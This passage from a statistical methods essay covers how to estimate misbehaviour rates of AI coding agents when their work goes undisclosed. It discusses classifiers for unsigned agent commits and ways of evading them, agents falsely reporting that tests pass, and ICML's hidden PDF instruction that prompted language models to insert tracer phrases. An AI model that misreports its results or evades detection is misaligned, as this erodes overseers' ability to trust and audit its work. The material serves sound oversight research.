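The assumption of unchanged conduct is also doubtful. GitHub (2026) describes four releases in April and early May, numbered 1.116 to 1.119, that gave Copilot's agents several new abilities, including read and write access to any open terminal. An agent with access to more terminals has more opportunities to do damage. Horikawa and colleagues found that the traces left by Copilot's coding agent, which commits from its own account, also changed that spring. The share of its commit messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. They suggest that a change in workflow templates may explain why their detectors did worse in those months. That agent is separate from the editor's label, but a study that pooled all Copilot commits would mix the two changes.

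Public commits also don't record which version of the editor a developer used or what its settings were, so an analyst would have to compare calendar weeks, during which some developers had updated and others had not. Since the setting was off at first, probably few people used the label before April. The analyst would therefore have almost no earlier labeled commits for comparison and could calculate only a single average for them all.

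The episode is therefore too messy to give a credible misbehavior rate. Microsoft could learn much more from its own records if it kept logs of which commits really contained agent work and which version each user had. A vendor could do better still by planning the change in advance, switching the label on for a random half of users, changing nothing else, and counting all agent actions in both halves. Random assignment would, on average, balance differences in users, tasks and agent versions between the halves. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Tchetgen Tchetgen recommended this general approach, arguing that people who design experiments can also design ways to deal with missing data, and gave instruments as an example.

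### Interviewers as instruments

Sun and colleagues tried instruments on a household survey of HIV prevalence in Mochudi, Botswana. Of the 4,997 adults interviewers contacted, 81% had a test result and 17% refused the test. Among those with a result, 21.4% had HIV. People who suspected they were infected might have been more likely to refuse.

The instruments were the interviewers' gender, age and years of experience. An interviewer's manner may affect whether someone agrees to a test but can't affect whether that person is infected, and the survey assigned interviewers at random. Three ways of using these instruments gave estimated infection rates of 24.1%, 25.8% and 26.0%. Ordinary reweighting by gender and interviewer characteristics, which assumes MAR, gave 21.3%.

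The 95% intervals for the new estimates were five to seven times as wide as the one for the simple rate, and all of them included 21.4%. Only one of the three methods produced statistically significant evidence that infected people were less likely to take the test. Allowing for concealment can easily make estimates too imprecise to show that any occurred.

A software project could have a similar instrument if it assigned incoming pull requests to maintainers at random and some maintainers always asked whether an agent had done the work. Being assigned to one of these maintainers would raise the chance of disclosure without affecting code the agent had already written. But if these maintainers also search harder for faults, the recorded outcome would depend on the maintainer, and the instrument would be invalid.

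The same study's simulations show how much depends on the rest of the model. Sun and colleagues generated data with a true average of 76.9% and a valid instrument, then analyzed them with models that were partly wrong. The 95% intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time:

| What was wrong | Method that relied on it | Intervals containing the truth, 2,000 observations | With 5,000 observations |
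|---|---|---|---|
| Model of who has a recorded outcome | Weighting | 81% | 50% |
| Model of the recorded outcomes | Regression | 66% | 30% |

Larger samples made the problem worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A combined method, which Sun and colleagues call doubly robust, produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time in both cases, because it needs only one of the two models to be right. Even that method requires correct models of the instrument and of how strongly the chance that an outcome is recorded depends on the outcome itself.

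*Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* applies both Heckman's model and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth's method to studies that use genetic variants to estimate how traits such as body weight affect disease.

### Shadow variables

Another approach uses a shadow variable, which is correlated with misbehavior but has no effect on disclosure once we account for whether misbehavior occurred. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to work by Xavier D'Haultfoeuille and by Wang, Shao and Kim. Wang Miao and others developed it into a general framework.

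Suppose a company knows that agents made all 100,000 changes to its code, as in the running example, but reviewers check for misbehavior only in the 60,000 changes with an AI label. Every change also goes through an automatic build, which tests whether the program still works. Builds fail after half of all misbehaviors and after a tenth of other actions:

| | All changes | Labeled, misbehavior | Labeled, no misbehavior |
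|---|---|---|---|
| Build failed | 11,040 | 300 | 5,940 |
| Build passed | 88,960 | 300 | 53,460 |

Let A be the number of misbehaviors, labeled or not, for each labeled one, and let B be the same ratio for other actions. If the build result doesn't affect labeling except through misbehavior, A and B are the same in both rows:

300A + 5,940B = 11,040

300A + 53,460B = 88,960

The solution is A = 4.33 and B = 1.64. The 600 labeled misbehaviors therefore represent 2,600 in total, which gives the true rate of 2.6%. The analyst didn't have to assume a distribution for the errors or know in advance how often builds fail after misbehavior. If builds failed equally often after both kinds of action, the two equations would contain the same information and have no unique solution.

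The method can give a badly wrong estimate if developers react to the shadow variable. Suppose they are half as likely to label any change whose build failed, whether or not the agent misbehaved. The first row would then have 150 labeled misbehaviors and 2,970 other labeled changes, and the equations would estimate the true rate at 20.6% instead of 2.6%. Developers may well react this way, since a failed build could make them hesitate to label the change. A test that the company runs months later, after the labels are fixed, would be a safer shadow variable.

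Zapzalka and colleagues also use later consequences to estimate how often insurers report false diagnoses. Their method relies on the fact that a false diagnosis does not affect a patient's later health as a real illness would. If a diagnosis has a weaker effect in an insurer's data than in data from a setting with no incentive to lie, some of the insurer's diagnoses are probably false, and they estimate how many from the size of the shortfall.

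The method could apply to an agent's claims that its tests pass. Suppose that, where a separate system verifies the tests, passing them makes a project four percentage points less likely to undo the change later. If an agent's own claims of success are associated with a reduction of only three points, about a quarter of those claims are false. This estimate assumes that the agent never reports a failure when the tests passed, that passing tests have the same effect in both settings, and that the comparison accounts for differences in task difficulty. The method doesn't require anyone to check logs, but it still needs records that identify the agent's work.

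### Varying the odds of misbehavior

When there is no believable instrument or shadow variable, an analyst can assume a value for the strength of concealment, calculate the true rate, and repeat the exercise with other values. Sun and colleagues cite James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein, among others, for this type of sensitivity analysis. For a yes-or-no outcome, let the odds of misbehavior be e^δ times as high in undisclosed work as in disclosed work:

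q0/(1 − q0) = e^δ × q1/(1 − q1)

If δ is zero, the two rates are equal. With a disclosed rate of 1% and a factor of 5, the odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.0505, so q0 is 4.8%. The true rate is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4.8%, or about 2.5%. Other factors give:

| Odds factor (e^δ) | Undisclosed rate (q0) | True rate (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
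| 10 | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 33.6% | 14.0% |

For rare misbehavior, the odds factor is nearly the same as a limit on the ratio q0/q1. For common misbehavior, it is more convenient because it can't produce a rate above 100%. If the disclosed rate is 30%, multiplying the rate by 5 gives an undisclosed rate of 150%, while multiplying the odds by 5 gives 68%. A factor of 5 also means that the odds of disclosure are one-fifth as high for misbehaviors as for other actions.

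A more useful question is often how large the factor must be to change a conclusion. To find this tipping point for a threshold T, first calculate the undisclosed rate that would put the true rate exactly at T:

q0* = (T − π q1)/(1 − π)

and then divide the odds of q0* by the odds of q1. If q0* is above 100%, no amount of concealment could push the true rate up to the threshold.

The company should review its agent's actions if the true rate is above 4%. With a disclosure rate of 60% and a disclosed rate of 1%, q0* is 8.5%, and the tipping point is a factor of 9.2. The company can skip review if it is confident that concealment is weaker than that factor. The tipping point falls to 5.5 at a disclosure rate of 30% and rises to 44 at 90%.

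Rankings of agents have tipping points too, as in the earlier comparison of revert rates. Suppose the published rates for two agents are 1% and 1.5%, and users disclose 60% of each agent's work. If the second agent's undisclosed work is no worse than its disclosed work, the ranking reverses once the first agent's odds factor exceeds 2.3.

The same calculation works for published figures when the disclosure rate is almost unknown. The LessWrong study of coding sessions found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of its public sessions. Public sessions are presumably a tiny share of all sessions, so the true rate is nearly the same as the rate in private ones. A claim that the true rate is between 1% and 5% therefore assumes that the odds of severe overselling in private sessions are between 0.55 and 2.9 times the odds in public ones.

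Evidence from elsewhere can help people judge whether a factor is plausible. In the Botswana survey, the three instrument-based estimates imply that the odds of infection were about two to five times as high among people without a test result as among similar people with one. In the invented default change, the odds of misbehavior were 2.2 times as high for newly disclosed actions as for those that users had disclosed all along, and they could be higher still for actions that remained undisclosed. So a factor of 2 or 3 is easy to believe for agents, and a conclusion that changes at that level needs better data. A conclusion that holds up to a factor of 40 is much safer, though a small group of deployments with very high misbehavior rates could still overturn it.

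## Detecting undisclosed agents with classifiers

A classifier might find some undisclosed agent work, whereas a sensitivity analysis only varies an assumption about it. This requires agents' commits to differ from human ones even without a signature. Researchers train the classifier on commits whose signatures show who wrote them, but first delete the signatures so that it must rely on other traces. They can then apply it to commits that never had a signature.

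### Training on masked commits

Horikawa and colleagues tested this approach on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They used bot accounts and co-author lines to identify commits by five agents. They then removed attributions, tool links and vendor templates from the commit messages, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. The researchers trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that memorizing a project's habits wouldn't improve the test results.

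Each detector gives every commit a score. The standard measure of such scores is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector, which weighs the words in the message and the code, reached 0.859. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, reached 0.802 with 16 examples and no special training, about the same as the word-based detector's 0.799.

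To flag commits, an analyst also has to choose a cutoff score. At the cutoff that Horikawa and colleagues chose, the best detector had a recall of 49.7% (it flagged about half of the agent commits) and a precision of 33.2% (a third of its flags were correct). Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test. For every 100,000 commits, these figures imply:

| | Agent commits | Human commits | All commits |
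|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,930 | 5,900 | 8,830 |
| Not flagged | 2,970 | 88,200 | 91,170 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate, the share of human commits that the detector flags, is therefore 5,900 out of 94,100, or 6.3%. Although this rate is low, most of the flags are wrong because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits.

### Recognizing long messages

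Detectors identify agents mostly by how they describe their changes. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words and the median human one has 10. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.792 for a detector with 32 features. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code commits only with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

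A detector that relies on message length will miss many people who conceal AI involvement. A developer who reviews an agent's code and commits it with a five-word message removes both the agent's signature and the long message that would have been the main clue. Someone who only turns off the co-author line leaves the long message in place and is easier to catch. Horikawa and colleagues caution that detecting masked commits is not the same as detecting undisclosed ones, and their recall of 49.7% probably overstates how well the detector would work on careful users.

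Masking also has to be thorough, because otherwise the detector can score well by reading labels that identify the agent. When the researchers left in co-author lines and the "Initial plan" lines that Copilot's agent writes, the AUC for Copilot among commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

### Why a balanced test looks better

*AgenTag* reports a much more encouraging result for pull requests, an F1 score of 0.89 at telling agents from humans. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. But the test sample contained equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If the detector's errors were equally common in both groups, it would flag about 89% of agent work and 11% of human work. Its precision would then depend on how common agents are:

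| Agents' share of the work | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5.9% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |

At the 5.9% share in the commit study, *AgenTag*'s detector would have about the same precision as the best commit detector but much higher recall. Pull requests contain more text than commits, which makes detection easier. The detector's F1 fell to 0.81 when it used only the text of the pull request and was tested on repositories absent from training.

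*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reached an F1 of 0.972 at identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. This was an easier problem than *AgenTag*'s because the data contained no human work, yet the classifier still recognized only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests. *AgenTag*, a later study by Ghaleb, found that removing self-identifying text lowers the F1 for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45 but hardly changes it for Codex. So hiding a signature helps users of some agents avoid detection much more than it helps users of others.

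### New agents and later months

Undisclosed work may come from an agent absent from the detector's training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by removing one agent at a time from training, along with every repository where it appeared. For Claude Code, the AUC of the best detector fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. The 32-feature detector ranked commits better, with an AUC of 0.702, but its cutoff, chosen for other agents, was far too high, so it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits and about 0.4% of human ones.

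*AgenTag* reports an AUC of 0.84 for separating an unseen agent's pull requests from those of agents it was trained on. This doesn't show that the method can separate an unseen agent's pull requests from those written by humans.

A detector's performance also changes over time. One trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. An analyst who only counted its flags could have mistaken a change in Copilot's messages for a change in how many people used Copilot.

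### From flagged commits to agent commits

Even an inaccurate detector can provide an estimate of how much work agents did, if its error rates are known. The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which addressed the same problem in medicine. The flagged commits consist of agent commits that the detector caught and human commits that it flagged by mistake:

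flagged share = recall × agent share + false-positive rate × (1 − agent share)

Solving for the agent share gives

agent share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the best commit detector, the formula gives (8.83% − 6.27%)/(49.7% − 6.27%) = 5.9%, the same share used to derive the false-positive rate. On new data, the analyst would know only the flagged share and would have to assume that the error rates still apply. Assuming a false-positive rate one percentage point too low would raise the estimate to 8.0%, and assuming one a point too high would lower it to 3.7%. Overestimating recall would also lower the estimate. If the detector caught only 30% of agent commits because more users wrote their own messages, but the analyst still assumed 49.7%, the formula would give 3.2% instead of 5.9%.

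The estimate becomes less reliable as the formula's denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, approaches zero. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags human and agent commits equally often, and the formula divides by zero. The best detector came close to this when Claude Code was absent from its training data. Claude Code made 6.0% of the commits, and the detector had 2.4% recall and 8.6% precision, so its false-positive rate was about 1.6%. With a denominator of less than 0.8 percentage points, an error of 0.1 points in the flagged share moves the estimate by about 13 points. A true share of 6% could therefore come out as 19% or −7%.

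Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the data. Estimates inside that range can be just as unreliable. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for misclassification lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false-positive rate came from a single error among 32 uninfected people.

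Samples of commits can be much larger, so random error is less of a problem. It is harder to ensure that the classifier's error rates are the same on the commits under study as on the commits used to measure them.

### Hidden agents among the human examples

The 6.3% false-positive rate counts every flagged "human" commit as a mistake, but some of them may be undisclosed agent work. If agents wrote 5% of the human-labeled commits and the detector caught half of those, its real false-positive rate would be 4.0%, and its precision would be about 60% instead of 33%. Every flag could be correct if, at the published recall, agents had written 12.6% of the "human" commits.

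The same uncertainty prevents an analyst from using the correction to find hidden agents in this dataset. The detector flags 6.3% of the human-labeled commits, and the false-positive rate is also 6.3% because it was measured on those same commits. Subtracting one from the other gives a hidden share of zero, no matter how many of the commits agents actually wrote.

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct measures of a detector's performance when some unlabeled agent work has been counted as human work. But the correction requires the share of agent work among the unlabeled examples, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

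Commits from before coding agents existed can be used to measure a classifier's false-positive rate, because agents can't have written them. Horikawa and colleagues collected 2.5 million from 2020 and 2021. But human commit messages had grown longer by 2023 and 2024, before the agents in the study appeared. A false-positive rate from 2020 would therefore probably be too low for human commits in 2026, and an estimate corrected with it would count people who write longer messages as hidden agents.

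*AgenTag* provides some evidence that detectors find agent work labeled as human. Its classifier gave 693 of the 6,618 human-labeled pull requests (10.5%) a better-than-even chance of being by an agent. Explicit signs of AI, which the classifier could not use, appeared in about 5% of all human-labeled pull requests but in 39% of those with scores above 0.9. Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests with the highest scores and found that 14 disclosed AI use, 16 had the structured format typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. *AgenTag* treats 10.5% as an upper bound on the share of hidden agent work, but the true share could be higher if many concealed agents write like humans.

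### Learning from labeled and unlabeled examples

The data include some confirmed agent work but no confirmed human work. Other fields often have the same problem, and the methods developed for it are known as positive-unlabeled learning. Medical records, for example, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the diseases a patient doesn't have.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start with an ordinary classifier that separates labeled examples from unlabeled ones. For commits, it would estimate the probability that a commit with characteristics X carries an agent's label. They then assume that the labeled cases are a random draw from all positive cases, which they call "selected completely at random". Every agent commit would then have the same chance of carrying a label, namely the disclosure rate π, so

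P(agent | X) = P(labeled | X) / π

The labeled share of commits that only agents would make gives π, because agents wrote all of them. Elkan and Noto estimate π by averaging the classifier's output over known positive examples. In a simulation where they had labeled a random 20% of the positive cases, the method estimated 19.3%.

If this assumption held for agents, disclosed records would be enough to estimate both the disclosure rate and the total amount of agent work. Selective disclosure breaks it. In this invented example, users who keep the agent's default message usually keep its label too:

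| Agent commits | Total | Labeled | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default message, recognizable as an agent's | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| Message rewritten by the user | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10% |
| All | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

An analyst who estimated π from the recognizable commits would get 60% and conclude that agents made 10,000 commits, half the true number. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the data, because the rewritten commits look human.

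Differences between tools cause the same problem. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) points out that the assumption can fail when the positive cases belong to several types and the mix of types differs between labeled and unlabeled data. Claude Code made 83% of the labeled agent commits in Horikawa and colleagues' data, and Codex made none because the study's rules couldn't identify its commits. The unlabeled agent commits almost certainly have a different mix of tools.

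Later methods let the chance of a label vary with recorded characteristics, an assumption called "selected at random". According to Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, this is enough if the analyst understands how cases come to be labeled. Otherwise a further assumption is necessary, and researchers have proposed several:

- **Separation.** No human commit looks like an agent commit. The similarity of Claude Code's commits to human commits of the same size makes this implausible.
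- **Probabilistic gap.** The more a positive case resembles a negative one, the less likely it is to be labeled. This fits users who rewrite messages, but not those who turn off the label and leave everything else unchanged.
- **Confidence scores.** Each labeled case comes with an estimate of how likely cases like it are to be positive. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use such scores to correct for biased labels.

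Kumagai and colleagues warn that earlier methods perform much worse when their assumptions are false. Their own method can tolerate scores that are consistently too high or too low, as long as the order is right. Correctly ordered scores are enough to rank commits, but counting how many are by agents requires accurate probabilities.

Some methods weight each labeled case by the inverse of its estimated chance of being labeled, as in the earlier reweighting of disclosed actions. *PUe* (2026) notes that the bias can be large if that estimate is wrong and close to zero. Like missing at random (MAR), the "selected at random" assumption fails if developers remove labels because of unrecorded faults.

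### Detecting agents in the browser

Websites can observe how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, which gives them more evidence than a finished commit does. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where seven browser agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. The agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while the students' moved continuously across the page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it.

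A classifier based on such behavior achieved an F1 above 0.999. One based only on the browser's technical characteristics, such as screen size and fonts, reached 0.82, partly because several agents ran in identical browsers. Cloudflare's free bot protection stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, which probably identified itself.

These results come from a closed test, in which the training data included every agent and every task. When Wang and colleagues withheld one task from training, the behavioral classifier's F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Combining behavior with browser characteristics kept F1 above 0.93. The researchers did not test the classifier on new agents, and they expect future agents to imitate humans better.

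The test is also too small to establish the classifier's precision on a real website. Only about 110 of the students' 546 visits were in the test set. Even if the classifier flagged none of them as agents, its true false-positive rate could be almost 3%. At that rate, if agents made 1% of a site's visits, only about a quarter of the flags might be correct.

Other researchers are adding signals that are harder to see from a web page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses the timing of network traffic and details of the connection, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) also tests agents configured to avoid detection. Unlike someone studying commits, a site owner can measure recall directly by sending known agents to the site, but only for agents the owner has.

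### From detected agents to a misbehavior rate

Finding undisclosed agents reveals their misbehavior rate only if detection doesn't depend on misbehavior. In the running example, 2,000 of the 40,000 undisclosed actions (5%) are misbehavior. Suppose a detector never flags human work and catches half of the agents' other actions:

| Share of misbehaviors detected | Misbehaviors detected | Other actions detected | Apparent undisclosed rate |
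|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 19,000 | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 400 | 19,000 | 2.1% |

Large changes are easier to detect and may contain more faults, which would make the apparent rate too high. But a developer who knows that the code is faulty may disguise it more carefully, which would make the rate too low.

Mistaken flags add a further error. At a precision of 33.2%, two-thirds of the flagged commits are human. If hidden agents' commits were faulty 5% of the time and the flagged human commits 0.8% of the time, 2.2% of all flagged commits would be faulty. An analyst who didn't know which flags were correct could conclude only that the hidden agents' rate was between 0%, if all the faulty commits were human, and 6.6%, if none were. Assuming a fault rate for the flagged human commits would give a single estimate, but the rate for all human commits may not apply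 to them, since the detector tends to flag people who make large changes. Assuming 1.6% instead of the correct 0.8% would lower the estimate for agents from 5% to 3.4%.

An analyst can partly check for this bias by masking the agent signatures in disclosed work, running the detector, and comparing its recall for faulty and fault-free commits. If the detector catches faulty commits 1.6 times as often as fault-free ones, dividing the odds of a fault among detected agents by 1.6 removes the bias and lowers the 7.8% in the table to 5%. But this works only if the same ratio applies to undisclosed work, where developers may have deliberately disguised the faulty commits.

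## Audits, anonymous surveys and overlapping records

A detector mostly finds undisclosed agents whose work resembles disclosed work. Auditors avoid this bias if they choose undisclosed actions at random and find out what happened in each one.

### Following up a random sample

The method comes from mail surveys. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed mailing a questionnaire to everyone in a sample and then sending interviewers to a random subsample of the people who hadn't replied. Canada's National Household Survey and the American Community Survey have both used this approach, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field. Applied to agents, the estimate is

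q ≈ π q1 + (1 − π) × (misbehaviors found / undisclosed actions audited)

Suppose an auditor in the running example examines 400 of the 40,000 undisclosed actions and finds 20 misbehaviors. The estimated misbehavior rate among undisclosed actions is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. Because undisclosed actions make up 40% of the total, the estimated rate across all actions is between about 1.9% and 3.6%. Without the audit, the worst-case range was 0.6% to 40.6%. Auditing 1,600 actions and finding the same rate would narrow the overall range to 2.2% to 3.1%.

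Hansen and Hurwitz's estimator is unbiased, as Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009) note in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*. It requires no assumption about why deployers conceal AI involvement, because the auditor chooses at random which undisclosed actions to examine. An audit is usually more thorough than the review that produced the disclosed rate, so auditors should examine some disclosed actions in the same way. Otherwise, undisclosed work will look worse simply because they searched it more thoroughly.

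### Who could draw the sample

A random sample requires a sampling frame, a list of the units from which to draw. Nobody has a complete list of undisclosed agent actions, but several organizations have part of one:

| Holder | What the list contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sessions with its own models, whether or not the resulting work carries a label | Other providers' models, models that users run on their own machines, and customers whose data the provider doesn't retain |
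| Hosting platform, such as GitHub | Every commit and pull request on the platform | Which of the unlabeled ones agents wrote |
| Employer | Its staff's code, and logs from the tools it supplies | Tools that staff use without permission, and all other companies |

Providers have the most useful records, since a session log can reveal a false report that never reached a commit. But the gaps in these records may not be random, because people with confidential work have good reason to choose tools that keep few records. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, allowed some of its 2026 reviewers to use language models for limited purposes. Those who uploaded papers had to choose tools that limit data retention, which could include self-hosted models, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. That rule protects authors but leaves auditors with fewer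 logs. Some reviewers suggested that conferences instead supply an approved model and log its use, which would create a sampling frame.

Employers' records also have gaps because some employees use AI in ways that break their organization's rules. Kim and colleagues cite a study with 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees said they had done this.

A hosting platform's list of commits is complete for that platform but contains mostly human work. If agents wrote 5% of unlabeled commits, an auditor would have to sample about 8,000 to include 400 by agents. A detector could reduce that number if the auditor sampled flagged commits at a high rate and unflagged ones at a low rate, then weighted each commit by the inverse of its sampling rate. The estimate would remain unbiased even with a poor detector, because every commit would have a known chance of selection.

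### When deployers refuse an audit

The auditor will often need a session log from the deployer, or a truthful answer about who wrote the code. Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that nearly everyone in the follow-up sample would respond, but deployers with something to hide may not.

Suppose deployers refuse in 100 of the 400 audits, and the other 300 reveal 15 misbehaviors. If the refused cases are like the rest, the undisclosed rate is still 5%. If none of the refused cases were misbehavior, it is 3.75%, and if all of them were, it is 28.75%. Ignoring sampling error, the true overall rate is between 2.1% and 12.1%. The range is 10 percentage points wide because 40% of actions were undisclosed and refusals leave a quarter of those unknown.

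*Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018), a study for the US Economic Census, treats refusals in the follow-up as missing at random (MAR). An audit of agents could do the same. The assumption would be no easier to defend, but it would apply to only 10% of all actions instead of 40%.

Late answers can also bias the result. A business outside the follow-up sample may eventually return its questionnaire. An unbiased estimate would ignore that answer, because the sample already represents such businesses. Thompson and colleagues say survey managers find ignoring late answers "extremely distasteful", so they include them. A company would introduce the same kind of bias if it audited 400 sessions and then added failures that other staff had volunteered.

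### An audit of chatbot use

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, did something close to an audit of undisclosed AI use, though of a chatbot rather than an agent. They asked 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had already donated their chat histories to share their records from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 425 agreed, and 408 had usable records. They then used a language model to examine the chats each person had while working on a study. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%.

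Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 767 were only about a quarter of the people eligible for the earlier study, and 76.5% of the final group also used other AI services whose logs the researchers didn't have.

On Prolific, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. If misbehavior by undisclosed agents is similarly concentrated, an audit of a few deployers could easily miss those responsible for most of it. Business surveys deal with a similar problem by pursuing every large company but only a sample of small ones. Auditors could likewise examine all the heaviest users of agents, but this might not be enough, because the Prolific workers who used ChatGPT most were not simply those who submitted the most.

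### Randomized response

Developers who would refuse an audit may still answer a question if the answer can't expose them. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner that the interviewer can't see. In a survey about agent use, the spinner could point to "I have submitted agent work without disclosing it" with probability p, and to "I have never done so" otherwise. The respondent says only whether the statement is true. Because a "yes" could refer to either statement, it doesn't reveal what that person did.

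Let h be the share of developers who have concealed agent work. Then

share answering yes = p h + (1 − p)(1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (share answering yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 300 of 1,000 developers say yes, h is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5, or 10%.

Protecting respondents makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, its variance is

h(1 − h)/n + p(1 − p)/((2p − 1)² n)

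The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the spinner. In the example the second term is about eight times the first, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Truthful direct answers from about 107 people would be equally precise. In Warner's example, where half the population has the trait, the method needs 400 respondents instead of 100. This ratio is higher for rarer behavior. Setting p closer to 1 would lower the ratio, but would also make each answer more revealing.

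Respondents also have to follow the instructions. If 5% of the developers distrusted the spinner and always said no, the share answering yes would fall to 28.5% and the estimate would fall from 10% to 7%. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on sensitive questions and notes that respondents sometimes misunderstand the randomizing device or ignore it. It also warns against assuming that the method that gives the higher estimate is more accurate.

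### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half also see the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share for whom it is true. If developers report an average of 1.4 true statements without the statement about concealing agent work and 1.5 with it, an estimated 10% have concealed agent work.

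*Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the technique to questioning language models, states that the technique assumes that adding the sensitive item does not change the answers to the other items and that respondents report the total truthfully. A respondent for whom every statement is true loses the protection, because the highest possible count reveals the answer to the sensitive item. Sehgal and colleagues therefore included both common and uncommon experiences in each list.

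They surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study:

| Method | Respondents | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| List experiment | 1,996 | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |

The list experiment had four times as many respondents as the direct question, but its interval was 1.6 times as wide. For the same precision, it would have needed about ten times as many respondents as the direct question, even though each person answered two lists to reduce the error. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant, so the survey provides no clear evidence that people hid their AI use when asked directly.

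The chat logs suggest that both methods may have missed a great deal of AI use. Of the 408 workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. About 63% of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users were like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate. Anonymity removes a reason to lie, but some workers may have forgotten a single use years earlier. The 68.4% may also be too high, because workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each and one classification error was enough to count someone as a user.

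Surveys of this kind have so far asked about AI use or cheating, not concealed agents. Newton's *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools*, for example, used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22% of the students surveyed had cheated in 2023/24. A survey of developers would need to ask how often they conceal agent work as well as whether they ever have. On Prolific, 68.4% of the observed workers had used ChatGPT at some point but only 1.0% of their submissions involved it, so the share of developers who have ever concealed agent work would be a very poor estimate of 1 − π. It would be more useful to ask whether the work from a developer's most recent agent session was undisclosed and whether the agent misbehaved, although developers can report only the misbehavior they noticed.

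### Planted tests in peer review

A hidden test can detect AI use without relying on disclosure. ICML banned about 63% of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all. Its organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told language models to include two particular phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They adapted the method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

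The commit detectors' false-positive rate was uncertain because the "human" examples might include agent work, but with the random phrases, the organizers could calculate how often an innocent review would contain both by chance. They put the probability of any false flag among roughly 53,000 reviews at 1 in 10,000, and a person also checked every flagged review.

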